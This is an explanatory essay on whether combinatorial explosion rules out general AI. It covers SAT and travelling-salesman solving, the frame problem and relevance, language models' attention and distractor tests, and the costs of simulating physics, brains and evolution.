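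A clause-learning solver traces the contradiction to its causes, finds only $x$ and $y$, and records the new clause "$x$ is false or $y$ is false". It then jumps back over the twenty irrelevant guesses to the point where it set $x$, and the new clause immediately forces $y$ to be false. It will never repeat that mistake anywhere in the tree. Newell and Simon saw the need for something like this in 1975, when they complained that programs used what they learned at one point of a search only at that point, and so kept rediscovering the same facts. They saw promise in Hans Berliner's attempt to trace a chess weakness back to the move that caused it.

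Modern solvers also save work by favoring variables from recent conflicts when they guess, restarting often while keeping the clauses they have learned, and deleting learned clauses that have not proved useful. They can now handle many formulas with millions of variables that come from checking chip designs and software, as well as planning tasks like Rintanen's satellite schedule.

The size of a search space is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to solve. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be coloured red or blue without three numbers of the same colour satisfying $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. The solver took two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes. The number of possible colourings has 2,356 digits, so the solver must have ruled out almost all of them without checking each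 one.

Researchers only partly understand why real formulas are so often easy to solve. One explanation is that many contain a "backdoor", a small set of variables that makes the rest easy to solve once the solver has set them correctly. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman reported in 2003 that a logistics problem with nearly 7,000 variables had a backdoor of 12, which can be set in only 4,096 ways. The solver still has to find the right 12 variables, and not every practical formula has a backdoor that small.

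### The travelling salesman records

The travelling salesman problem is the clearest example of the gap between worst cases and real ones, because researchers have kept records for seventy years. The University of Waterloo's list of record exact solutions begins with 49 cities in 1954 and had reached only 67 by 1975. The record is now 85,900. According to the university's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, the points come from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories. A program called Concorde solved it in 2005 and 2006.

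Nobody can compare that many tours one by one, so the proof that a tour is shortest relies on a lower bound. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains the method using the problem of touring 81,998 South Korean bars, which the team solved in 2025. The program first relaxes the problem by allowing fractions of a link between two stops. The fractions at each stop must add up to two, since a tour arrives once and leaves once. The relaxed problem is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently without a branching search. Every real tour is also a permitted answer to the relaxed problem, so no tour can be shorter than the relaxed optimum.

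At first this bound is too low, because the relaxed answer may consist of several separate loops. The program therefore adds rules that every tour obeys but the current answer breaks. For example, the links leaving any group of stops must add up to at least two. Each added rule, or cutting plane, raises the bound. When new rules stop raising the bound, the program splits the problem, for example into tours that use a certain link and tours that do not, and computes a bound for each part. If the bound for a part is at least as high as the best tour already known, the program discards all the tours in that part at once.

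| Tour | Stops | Year solved | Subproblems searched | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US historic sites | 49,603 | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| UK pubs | 49,687 | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| Dutch monuments | 57,912 | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| Japanese stores | 40,426 | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| South Korean bars | 81,998 | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The times are what a single processor core would have needed. The Korean tour took three months on up to several hundred cores. Although it has the most stops, its search tree is by far the smallest, because the University of Waterloo team spent much longer on each subproblem. Before every split, for instance, the program tried out 16 ways of splitting. The team wondered whether it had been lucky with this example, but could not do enough runs to find out.

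The worst-case guarantee is almost useless for predicting these results. Computational Complexity reports that the best known exact algorithm takes roughly $2^n$ steps, and that the October 2026 refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not lower that number, because translating a tour into a satisfiability problem adds too many variables. For 81,998 stops, $2^n$ has more than 24,000 digits.

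Finding an excellent tour is also much easier than proving that it is the best. Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the leading heuristic program, received the Korean data on 10 December 2024 and had a first tour within an hour. The next day he had one that later proved to be the shortest possible. The proof took most of the remaining three months or so.

For still larger maps, no one has proved that the best known tour is the shortest. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, Yuichi Nagata cut 44 metres from the best known round-the-world tour in October 2025. The new tour is about 7.5 million km long, and a lower bound puts it at most 0.0471 per cent above the shortest possible length.

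### Problems that resist pruning

The solvers' weaknesses are as well documented as their successes. One example is the problem of putting eleven pigeons into ten holes with at most one pigeon to a hole. A person can see by counting that this is impossible. Written as a satisfiability problem, it has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 561 clauses, which is tiny by industrial standards. Yet ordinary clause-learning solvers become extremely slow with only a few more pigeons.

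Armin Haken explained why in 1985. When a solver learns a clause, it in effect applies resolution, the rule that combines two clauses into a third. In the example with $x$, $y$ and $z$, the learned clause is what remains of the other two after $z$ cancels out. So when a solver shows that a formula has no solution, its learned clauses in effect form a resolution proof. Haken showed that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle is exponentially long in the number of holes. Better guesses therefore can't let this type of solver prove the principle quickly, because no short proof exists. Unlike most hardness results, the theorem does not assume P ≠ NP.

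The length of the proof does depend on the method. Solvers that can reason about sums have short proofs of the pigeonhole principle, because they can add up the pigeons and compare the total with the number of holes. Newell and Simon had made a similar point with a chessboard that has lost two diagonally opposite corners. The problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement would take "heavenly patience". But the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, the dominoes cannot cover the board. Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis later proved that resolution also needs exponentially long proofs for larger boards of this kind.

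A change of representation can thus remove an explosion completely, but somebody has to think of it. Newell and Simon conceded that they might only have moved the search from possible solutions to possible representations, and called the discovery of new representations largely unexplored. AI systems have since begun to do some of this work, which bears out McCarthy's reply to Lighthill that heuristics need not come from people. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) describes tests in which the researcher Dmitry Rybin gave OpenAI's model five problems from MIPLIB, a standard library of hard optimisation problems. The model devised methods for each one, combining its own heuristics and tree searches with mathematical proofs and existing software. Rybin reported that it solved three open problems to proven optimality, in 11, 20 and 34 minutes, though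 MIPLIB's records still listed all three as open in late November 2026. For one of them, a packing problem, a commercial solver had found the best known solution in 2019 after about 11 hours, but had not proved it optimal. The model improved the known results for a fourth problem and made no progress on the fifth in 150 minutes.

Other problems are hard because they contain very little structure to exploit. In a random 3-SAT formula, each clause contains three variables chosen at random and rules out one of their eight combinations of values. A formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses therefore has $2^n \times (7/8)^m$ solutions on average. That average drops below one at about 5.19 clauses per variable. In large formulas, solutions disappear earlier, at about 4.27, because a few formulas with very many solutions inflate the average.

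Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest to solve near the same ratio, about 4.27 clauses per variable, as David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque showed in experiments in 1992. Formulas with few clauses have many solutions, so a solver soon finds one, and in formulas with many clauses, wrong guesses quickly lead to contradictions. Near 4.27, a wrong guess may not cause a contradiction until the solver has set most of the variables. Solvers that have to prove there is no solution can fail on formulas there with only several hundred variables. When a solution does exist, however, methods from statistical physics can often find one just below the peak, even in formulas with a million variables.

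Formulas above the peak are easier than those at the peak, but still hard. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed ratio above the peak, almost every random formula needs an exponentially long resolution proof. Adding clauses lowers the exponent but does not remove it. The new algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis beat this limit for very large formulas, so they must use methods that resolution cannot match. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed within a month.

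Hard travelling salesman problems also exist. *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) constructs maps on which the program needs exponentially many rules about links leaving a group of stops. With fewer, it returns separate loops whose total length is less than that of the best tour. On maps where distance can depend on direction, the number of rules needed grows at least as fast as $1.618^n$. Some of the maps are ordinary points on a plane. Concorde's solving time on the new maps grows exponentially, even though the relaxed bound is very close to the length of the best tour.

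Cryptographers try to remove all structure that a search could use. They design a cipher so that a key with one wrong digit produces text as meaningless as a key with every digit wrong. Nothing then shows that a guess is close, so A* cannot estimate the remaining distance and there are no subgoals to aim for. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. According to Newell and Simon, no method can do better than luck on a problem without structure, and breaking such a cipher is nearly that kind of problem.

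### A smaller exponent

Pruning usually makes the exponent smaller but leaves the growth exponential. Alpha-beta pruning with perfect move ordering searches $d$ levels by examining about as many positions as a full search of $d/2$ levels, as if chess had about six moves per position instead of 35. A computer a million times faster would add about four levels to a full search and about eight to a perfectly pruned one. Gains of this size are enough to beat a world champion, but far too small to solve a game of 80 levels.

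Search avoids exponential growth only when the problem has structure it can use. Correct subgoals at regular intervals divide the problem into segments that can be searched separately, so the numbers of sequences are added instead of multiplied. With a subgoal every three steps, a problem of 120 steps with 10 options at each step requires 40,000 sequences instead of $10^{120}$. Algebra, Nim and the mutilated chessboard have structure that makes search unnecessary.

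This weakens the general argument against AGI, which infers an impossible amount of work from a huge number of possibilities. The inference fails for world-champion-level chess, most chip-checking formulas and tours of 80,000 stops. It holds for well-made ciphers and for random formulas at the peak of difficulty, but people can't solve those either, so AGI does not require solving them. A critic would have to find problems that people handle routinely and that have no structure a machine could use.

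All of these programs also start with a problem that somebody has already set out. The rules of chess fix the possible moves, and a salesman's map lists every stop. Newell and Simon wrote that how a system could construct its own description of a problem in a concrete situation was still on the frontier of research.

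## The objection from relevance in an open world

A chess program has a fixed list of possible moves, but a shopkeeper who wants to know why her shop is losing money has no list of possible causes. The cause might be her prices, a rude assistant or roadworks two streets away, and almost any other fact might matter too. Several critics of AI have argued that the real explosion happens before any search begins, when a reasoner has to decide which facts to consider. If a machine knows 1,000 facts and any combination of them might be relevant, there are $2^{1000}$ combinations to consider, or about $10^{301}$. Lighthill had a similar worry about groups of facts. Heuristics for searching a tree don't help with this choice, because it has to be made before there is a tree to search.

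### Dreyfus on chess and horse races

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early and detailed case of this kind in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He argued that a chess player first "zeroes in" on a part of the board that looks promising or dangerous, and then starts "counting out", which means working through moves and replies one at a time, as a program does. As evidence, Dreyfus used a transcript of a player thinking aloud, which Simon had quoted in support of heuristic search. The player begins by noticing that his opponent's rook is undefended, and only then starts to calculate.

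Dreyfus proposed that the player found the rook because cues from all over the board stayed at the edge of his awareness and made it stand out. He called this "fringe consciousness", a term he took from the psychologist William James. Similarly, someone who knows a house well sees its front as thicker than a facade because they are dimly aware of the rooms behind it. Dreyfus thought it made little sense to suppose that the player had checked every piece unconsciously. If unconscious counting is fast and accurate, the player should let it run until the best move comes to mind. If it is not, he gains nothing by switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process.

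The argument against unconscious checking is weaker than it looks, because an unconscious process could be good at spotting loose pieces but bad at following long sequences, and then it would make sense to switch to conscious counting. AlphaGo and the chess program Leela Chess Zero divide the work in roughly this way. A neural network processes the whole board at once and suggests promising moves, and a search then checks them. Dreyfus was right that good players do more than count out, as de Groot's experiments also suggest, but digital computers can do both kinds of work. He had granted that a computer could in principle simulate any physical device that processes information, including a brain, but he thought that solving the equations would take far too long.

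Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, but in 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him. The MIT researcher Seymour Papert opened a draft reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, by accusing him of reviving an "old game" of inventing curious arguments about AI.

Dreyfus put more weight on the example of betting on horses than on chess, whose rules fix a finite list of possibilities. A bettor usually looks at the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and now and then such a fact decides the race. A machine would never finish examining every factor of this sort, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. It could not sample the ignored factors at random either, because nobody can write the list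 it would need to sample from. People manage, according to Dreyfus, because they can keep an "infinity of facts" on the fringes of consciousness.

A finite brain cannot hold infinitely many facts, so people must manage without considering every one. A bettor who happens to hear the jockey shouting at the owner realises that it matters, although he would never have put it on a list of relevant facts. Bettors who do not hear it bet without that information. To match people, then, a machine has to recognise that a fact is important when it comes up, but it does not have to survey all the facts that might have come up.

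### The frame problem

In 1969, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a related difficulty while trying to express everyday actions in logic. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add a premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. The difficulty of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged became known as the frame problem.

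The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with two rules. One gives an object's colour after someone paints it, and the other gives its position after someone moves it. Suppose a robot paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can conclude that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because the rules leave open whether moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add a rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, and similar rules for nearly every pairing of an action with a property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that comes to almost 100,000 rules.

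This is a nuisance, but the number grows as a product, not exponentially, so the technical frame problem was never a combinatorial explosion in the strict sense. The obvious remedy is one general rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. But if the robot learns that it moved the object into a pot of red paint, it should stop believing that the object is blue. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion. Some early versions gave absurd answers to simple stories, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

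Philosophers borrowed the name for a much wider question, which Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers only superficially related to the original. When a robot that stores its knowledge as sentences takes a cup from a cupboard, it has to update the location of the cup and of any spoon inside it, but it can leave the room temperature and the teapot alone. If it knew as much as a person, it couldn't recheck every sentence each time it moved its arm. Most programs of this type update only what the action directly concerns, so they can miss the spoon.

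A rule that tells the robot what is relevant faces another difficulty, because relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now clear. The programmer could write separate rules for each context, but the robot would then have to recognise its context, which requires picking out the relevant features of the situation. Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts.

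The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no boundary fixed in advance can separate relevant beliefs from irrelevant ones, because any belief may turn out to bear on any other. He was thinking of how scientists test theories. Nobody in 1890 would have listed the behaviour of uranium salts among the facts relevant to the age of the Earth, but the discovery of radioactivity greatly changed the estimates. Fodor compared the robot to Hamlet, whose problem was when to stop thinking.

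One reply is that people miss spoons too, and an AGI only has to do as well as people. Fodor objected that this doesn't explain how people or machines come to consider some facts and ignore others. Another reply is that a system can have access to everything it knows without reading through it all. On a search engine, someone who types "banana" and "mandolin" gets every page that contains both words, out of billions, in a fraction of a second. But a person had to choose those two words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the real mystery as how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins matter to its task.

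### Selecting facts without listing the combinations

The figure of $10^{301}$ rests on the false assumption that a reasoner has to consider each combination of facts separately. A system that checks each fact in turn for relevance makes 1,000 decisions, and those decisions can pick out any of the $2^{1000}$ combinations.

Judging facts one at a time would be too crude, since a fact may matter only because of another. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, take account of this with a method called attention. The network splits its input into items, usually words or pieces of words, and computes three lists of numbers for each: a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of items by multiplying one item's query with the other's key, number by number, and adding up the products. It then turns an item's scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to blend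 the values into a new description of that item. Items with very small weights have almost no influence on the description.

With 1,000 items there are at most $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 10^6$ scores. A large model computes many such sets of scores. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers with 96 sets each, or about nine billion scores in all. Doubling the number of items quadruples the number of scores, so the growth is polynomial.

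The layers handle facts that matter only in combination. Suppose a text mentions that the passport is in the blue bag and, much later, that the blue bag is in the car. For someone looking for the passport, the second sentence matters only because of the first. One layer can link the two mentions of the bag, and a later layer can use the link to connect the passport with the car. The network can do this without listing all the pairs, triples and larger groups of sentences.

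No such method works on a problem without structure, such as a well-made cipher, but people fail at those too. The facts that matter in everyday life usually have a detectable connection with the task, and the network learns such connections from its training text. This also partly explains the bananas and mandolins. A model associates a topic with a distant fact because similar associations helped it predict text during training, and nobody has to type in the right keywords.

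### Tests with irrelevant information

Attention lets a model select information with little computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the model selects well. Researchers have tested how well models select by adding irrelevant information to problems the models can otherwise solve.

*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2025 conference paper by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested language models on school arithmetic problems with an added remark that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the test, scored about 95 per cent on the ordinary problems and 77 per cent on those with a remark. One small model's score fell by about 65 percentage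 points.

Even a remark on a completely different subject can cause a model to make mistakes. Meghana Rajeev and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model was more than twice as likely to get a maths problem wrong when they added the fact that cats sleep most of their lives. They used an automated search to find phrases that mislead models, so ordinary irrelevant remarks probably have a smaller effect.

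*NoLiMa*, a 2025 test by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, comes closer to the bananas and mandolins. They hid one useful sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and notice that this fact is relevant to the question. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.3 per cent on short texts and 69.7 per cent on texts of about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. At that length, most of the other models scored less than half as well as they had on short texts.

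These are serious failures, but they don't look like a combinatorial explosion. The longer text has perhaps 1,500 more sentences, which multiplies the number of possible combinations of sentences by about $10^{450}$. A system that had to go through the combinations would have scored zero, whereas GPT-4o's score fell by 30 percentage points.

Extra thinking time does not always help. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and added irrelevant figures. These figures distracted Anthropic's Claude models more the longer they reasoned, but mostly did not distract OpenAI's reasoning models. Some of these systems had a practical problem knowing when to stop thinking, much as Fodor had described.

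Developers have since replaced all of the models that received these scores. People also make this kind of mistake. In 1980, mathematics educators in Grenoble told primary-school children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children answered by combining the two numbers.

### Counting contingencies

In the more recent *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022) count the situations a machine might face instead of the facts it knows. They begin with a washing machine that has two sensors. One reports whether the load is light or heavy, and the other whether the water is fairly clean or dirty. The machine must therefore handle four combinations of readings, or contingencies. Each added sensor doubles the number, so 20 sensors give 1,048,576.

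The surroundings multiply the number of contingencies again. If room temperature affects the wash and can be cold, medium or hot, there are three times as many. With $A$ sensors that each have $s$ possible readings, and $E$ features of the environment that each have $t$ possible states, the number is $s^A \times t^E$. If all four quantities are five, that is already nearly ten million. For a small colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, Haug and colleagues arrive at about $10^{28{,}854}$ contingencies. The usual calculation gives a much larger number, about $10^{72{,}247}$, because the red, green and blue levels of a pixel vary independently. Haug and colleagues conclude that a general AI would have to be so complex that its designers could not deal with all its contingencies.

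But a designer can deal with many contingencies at once. If a machine has 20 heat sensors that each report either "normal" or "overheating", the rule "switch off if any sensor reports overheating" covers all 1,048,576 combinations of readings. Image recognition works despite the huge number of possible images because a trained network responds in similar ways to similar pictures. The human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, so people cope with even more contingencies than these machines do.

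Haug and colleagues concede part of this objection. If each sensor works independently of the others, the designer can check them separately, and 20 sensors with two states each give only 40 cases. They also accept that expertise and repeated testing reduce the danger, and that most possible images are random noise that no camera will ever record. But they maintain that the environment still multiplies the cases, even for loosely connected designs.

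Their argument is more convincing about testing than about operation. Nobody can test a million combinations of a washing machine's readings by hand, let alone every image. But if a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its designers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases, however many contingencies there are. This holds only if the tests resemble the situations in which people will use the system. Nor would 3,000 tests reliably reveal much rarer failures, which matter when a single one can kill somebody.

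Most of the failures that Haug and colleagues describe began with something the designers had left out. IBM's Watson, playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, repeated an answer that the host had just ruled wrong, because its programmers had not provided for this. An image classifier took a husky for a wolf because the picture had snow in it, as did all its training pictures of wolves. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had software that made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. To prevent these failures, the designers needed to realise that repeated answers, snow and jaywalkers mattered, and a longer list of sensor readings would not have been enough. Dreyfus raised the same problem with his horse race.

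### Whether a machine can frame a problem

The remaining objection does not depend on large numbers. Critics who make it doubt that a computer can, by itself, turn a vague situation into a definite problem with a goal, possible actions and relevant features. Something has to do this before anyone can apply a heuristic or compare facts with a goal.

Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, call this ability relevance realization and propose that it is what makes a system cognitive. As later writers describe the theory, the system uses competing strategies that limit each other, such as exploring new options and exploiting known ones, or focusing and spreading its attention. It shifts effort between them depending on what is working. Nothing in this description rules out a machine, and Timothy Lillicrap later helped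 build AlphaGo.

In the lecture *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, John Vervaeke compares the theory to Darwin's. Relevant things have no property in common, so there can be no science of relevance itself, but there can be a science of the process that finds it. Similarly, no trait makes an organism fit in every environment, but natural selection still produces fit organisms.

Vervaeke is also one of the authors of a paper that goes much further. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm can fully capture the process, and therefore that cognition is not at bottom computation. (Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also deny that computers can match human intelligence, but they argue from the mathematics of complex systems.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

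1. Organisms live in a "large world", where problems are ill-defined and nobody can list in advance everything that may matter.
2. An algorithm works in a "small world" that its programmer has defined, openly or implicitly.
3. Heuristics can't bridge the gap, because a heuristic works only after something has picked out the relevant features.
4. If an algorithm picks them out by solving a further problem, that problem needs a frame too, and so on without end.
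5. Organisms do pick out what is relevant, so they must do it by some process that is not an algorithm.

The fourth step shows that a reasoner can't settle every question of relevance by reasoning about it first. At some point it must respond to some things and not to others. Organisms stop the regress this way, and so do trained networks. A network's attention mechanism gives a word a high weight without first solving a separate problem about which words to weigh. The regress is therefore a serious objection to the kind of robot Dreyfus and Fodor had in mind, which looks up rules of relevance in a database, but a much weaker one to a system whose responses come from training.

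Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They suggest that if mathematics escapes complete formalisation, we shouldn't be surprised that the world does too. That may be right, but a machine can be very good at arithmetic without proving every truth about numbers, and it might likewise judge relevance as well as people do without a complete theory of relevance. People have no such theory, and engineers built language models without one. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) examines one of the main candidates, the idea that brains constantly predict their input and act to reduce their errors, and concludes that neither it nor any other framework in cognitive science has solved the problem of relevance.

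In the second step, Jaeger and colleagues hold that algorithms can only imitate the framing of problems, and can't identify any problem that their rules don't already contain, "explicitly or implicitly". A language model told about the shopkeeper's losses can ask about her rent and footfall, suggest likely causes and propose a way to test them. It learned to do this from text in which people had framed similar problems. If that means the new problem was implicitly in its rules, it is hard to see what a machine could do that would count against the claim. Otherwise, the claim is already false. It is easier to test a narrower version, which predicts that models will judge relevance badly in situations unlike anything in their training, as the husky classifier did when an image contained snow.

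Jaeger and colleagues also argue that things are relevant only to a being with goals of its own, and that those goals come from the need to stay alive. An algorithm has no such need, so in their words algorithms "never even encounter" the problem of relevance. On this view, a machine could diagnose the shop's troubles correctly without caring whether the shop survives. An accountant can also do this work without caring, and AGI as usually defined requires only that the machine can do the work.

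## The objection from simulating brains, evolution and physics

Engineers who cannot explain how people judge relevance could try to copy the brain, which already does it, or simulate the evolution that produced the brain. Critics have argued that either project would take an impossible amount of computing. Another objection is that any intelligent machine, however it is built, has to predict a world whose possible futures multiply with every step ahead.

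### The cost of exact physics

The simplest quantum particles have two basic states, such as spin up and spin down, and can also be in combinations of the two. A full description of one particle gives a number, called an amplitude, for each basic state. Describing a group takes an amplitude for every joint arrangement of the particles' basic states, so two particles require four amplitudes, three require eight and $n$ require $2^n$.

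De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025) calculate how much memory this takes for qubits, the two-state units of a quantum computer, in *Universal Quantum Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*. At standard precision each amplitude takes 16 bytes, so 32 qubits need about 69 gigabytes, which a well-equipped desktop computer can hold. Fifty qubits need about 18 million gigabytes. The supercomputer JUPITER had room for only an eighth of that, so the team stored each amplitude in 2 bytes, which lost some precision. One more qubit would double the memory needed. A system of 300 particles has more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe, as Jahromi, Kshetrimayum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Networks for Materials Simulation and Quantum Chemistry*. Exact chemistry simulations face the same growth, and the technologist Ramez Naam has used this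 to argue that gains in machine intelligence will come to require a great deal of computation.

Physicists can often avoid the full list. It is so long because of entanglement, the quantum correlations that are lost when each particle is described separately. In the lowest-energy states of many materials, the entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows with the region's boundary, not its volume. A chain of particles then has a short description, with two matrices for each particle. The size of the matrices, $\chi$, limits how much entanglement they can represent. For 100 particles and $\chi = 100$, the matrices contain at most $100 \times 2 \times 100^2$, or two million, numbers, while the full list has about $10^{30}$. The method fails when entanglement spreads through the whole system, as it tends to in simulations of long periods of time.

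None of this limits AGI unless thinking depends on the exact quantum state of the brain. Another computer can run a laptop's programs without simulating the electrons in the laptop's chips, because only the pattern of ones and zeros matters. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff think that brains are different, and that quantum states in tiny tubes inside neurons contribute to thought. By the standard calculation, the warm surroundings would destroy such states within about $10^{-13}$ seconds, whereas neural processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Penrose and Hameroff's theory requires the states to last far longer, and relies on a speculative account of gravity to explain how they could.

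Simulating a brain neuron by neuron avoids the combinatorial explosion, because doubling the number of neurons only about doubles the computation. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates that a very simple model neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, so simulating one would take about $10^{14}$ operations a second with the simple model and $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ with the realistic one. The supercomputer JUPITER can do about $10^{18}$. More detailed models could take up to 10,000 times as much computation as the realistic one, but it would still grow roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

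Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define whole brain emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". The main difficulty now is a lack of data. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, researchers would have to record a brain's activity and map its wiring before they could model it, and they have not finished this work even for a fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined a wave of online videos in which a simulated fly seemed to play video games. The people who made the videos had used a real wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. But most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one piece of music that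 it could not play any other.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a stronger claim, which is that no amount of computing or data would be enough. The first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in the same week as ChatGPT. Its argument, slightly simplified, goes like this:

1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
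2. The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and hold that engineers will never match even the general abilities of a crow. They kept the core argument in their 2025 second edition and also applied it to large language models.

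They define a complex system as, among other things, one whose behaviour depends on more than its last step or two and can't be averaged over time without losing information. A sample of its past is therefore a poor guide to its future. They add that even an approximate model must fail, because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality".

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, disputes the second and fourth steps. He is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. He defines simulating another system's ability as getting the same results by any method, and emulating it as following the same procedure. He argues that AGI only has to simulate human abilities. It also doesn't have to match any particular person, because human abilities vary and a machine only has to fall within their range.

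Rapaport objects to the fourth step by distinguishing "no known method" from "no possible method". Landgrebe and Smith say they mean mathematical impossibility, and give the halting problem as an example. Alan Turing proved by contradiction that no single program can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof for brains. They review current mathematical methods and cite physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that a breakthrough will never come.

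Landgrebe and Smith demand so much of a model because they think a machine that replaces people in natural surroundings can't rely on inexact predictions. But people rely on them all the time, and Rapaport argues that leaving things out is part of what makes a model useful. A balloonist who knew the position of every gas atom, for example, would find it harder to fly the balloon.

The evidence since then also favours Rapaport. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Developers have since collected the data and built language models that hold long conversations, without emulating a brain. Rapaport also underestimated these models, writing in 2023 that they had no real ability to reason or make plans, but his reply doesn't depend on that claim. Landgrebe and Smith's argument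 now supports only the warning that a system trained on the past may fail when the world changes, as people may too.

### Repeating evolution's search

If copying the brain is too hard, engineers might repeat the evolution that produced it. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too.

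Evolution cannot have produced human intelligence by trying every possible genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so the number of possible genomes of that length has nearly two billion digits. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have ever lived, which means that only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes were ever tried. Evolution mostly worked by keeping small improvements.

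Even so, a direct rerun would be enormously expensive. Shulman and Bostrom assume $10^{19}$ insects with 100,000 neurons each, and multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives $10^{25}$ neurons alive at any moment. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to run them a billion times faster than life. With the very simple model neuron, that takes

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times 10^{3} = 10^{37}$$

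operations a second, and the most detailed models raise this to $10^{44}$. (Shulman and Bostrom give $10^{31}$ as the bottom of the range, but the cheapest models they mention would need about $10^{34}$.) The fastest computer of 2012 managed $10^{16}$. At the pace of improvement they assume, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, another century would add about 15 zeros.

An engineer could avoid much of this computation. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, with tests that get harder by small steps. Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. But their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which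 evolution didn't have to simulate.

### Whether evolution was lucky

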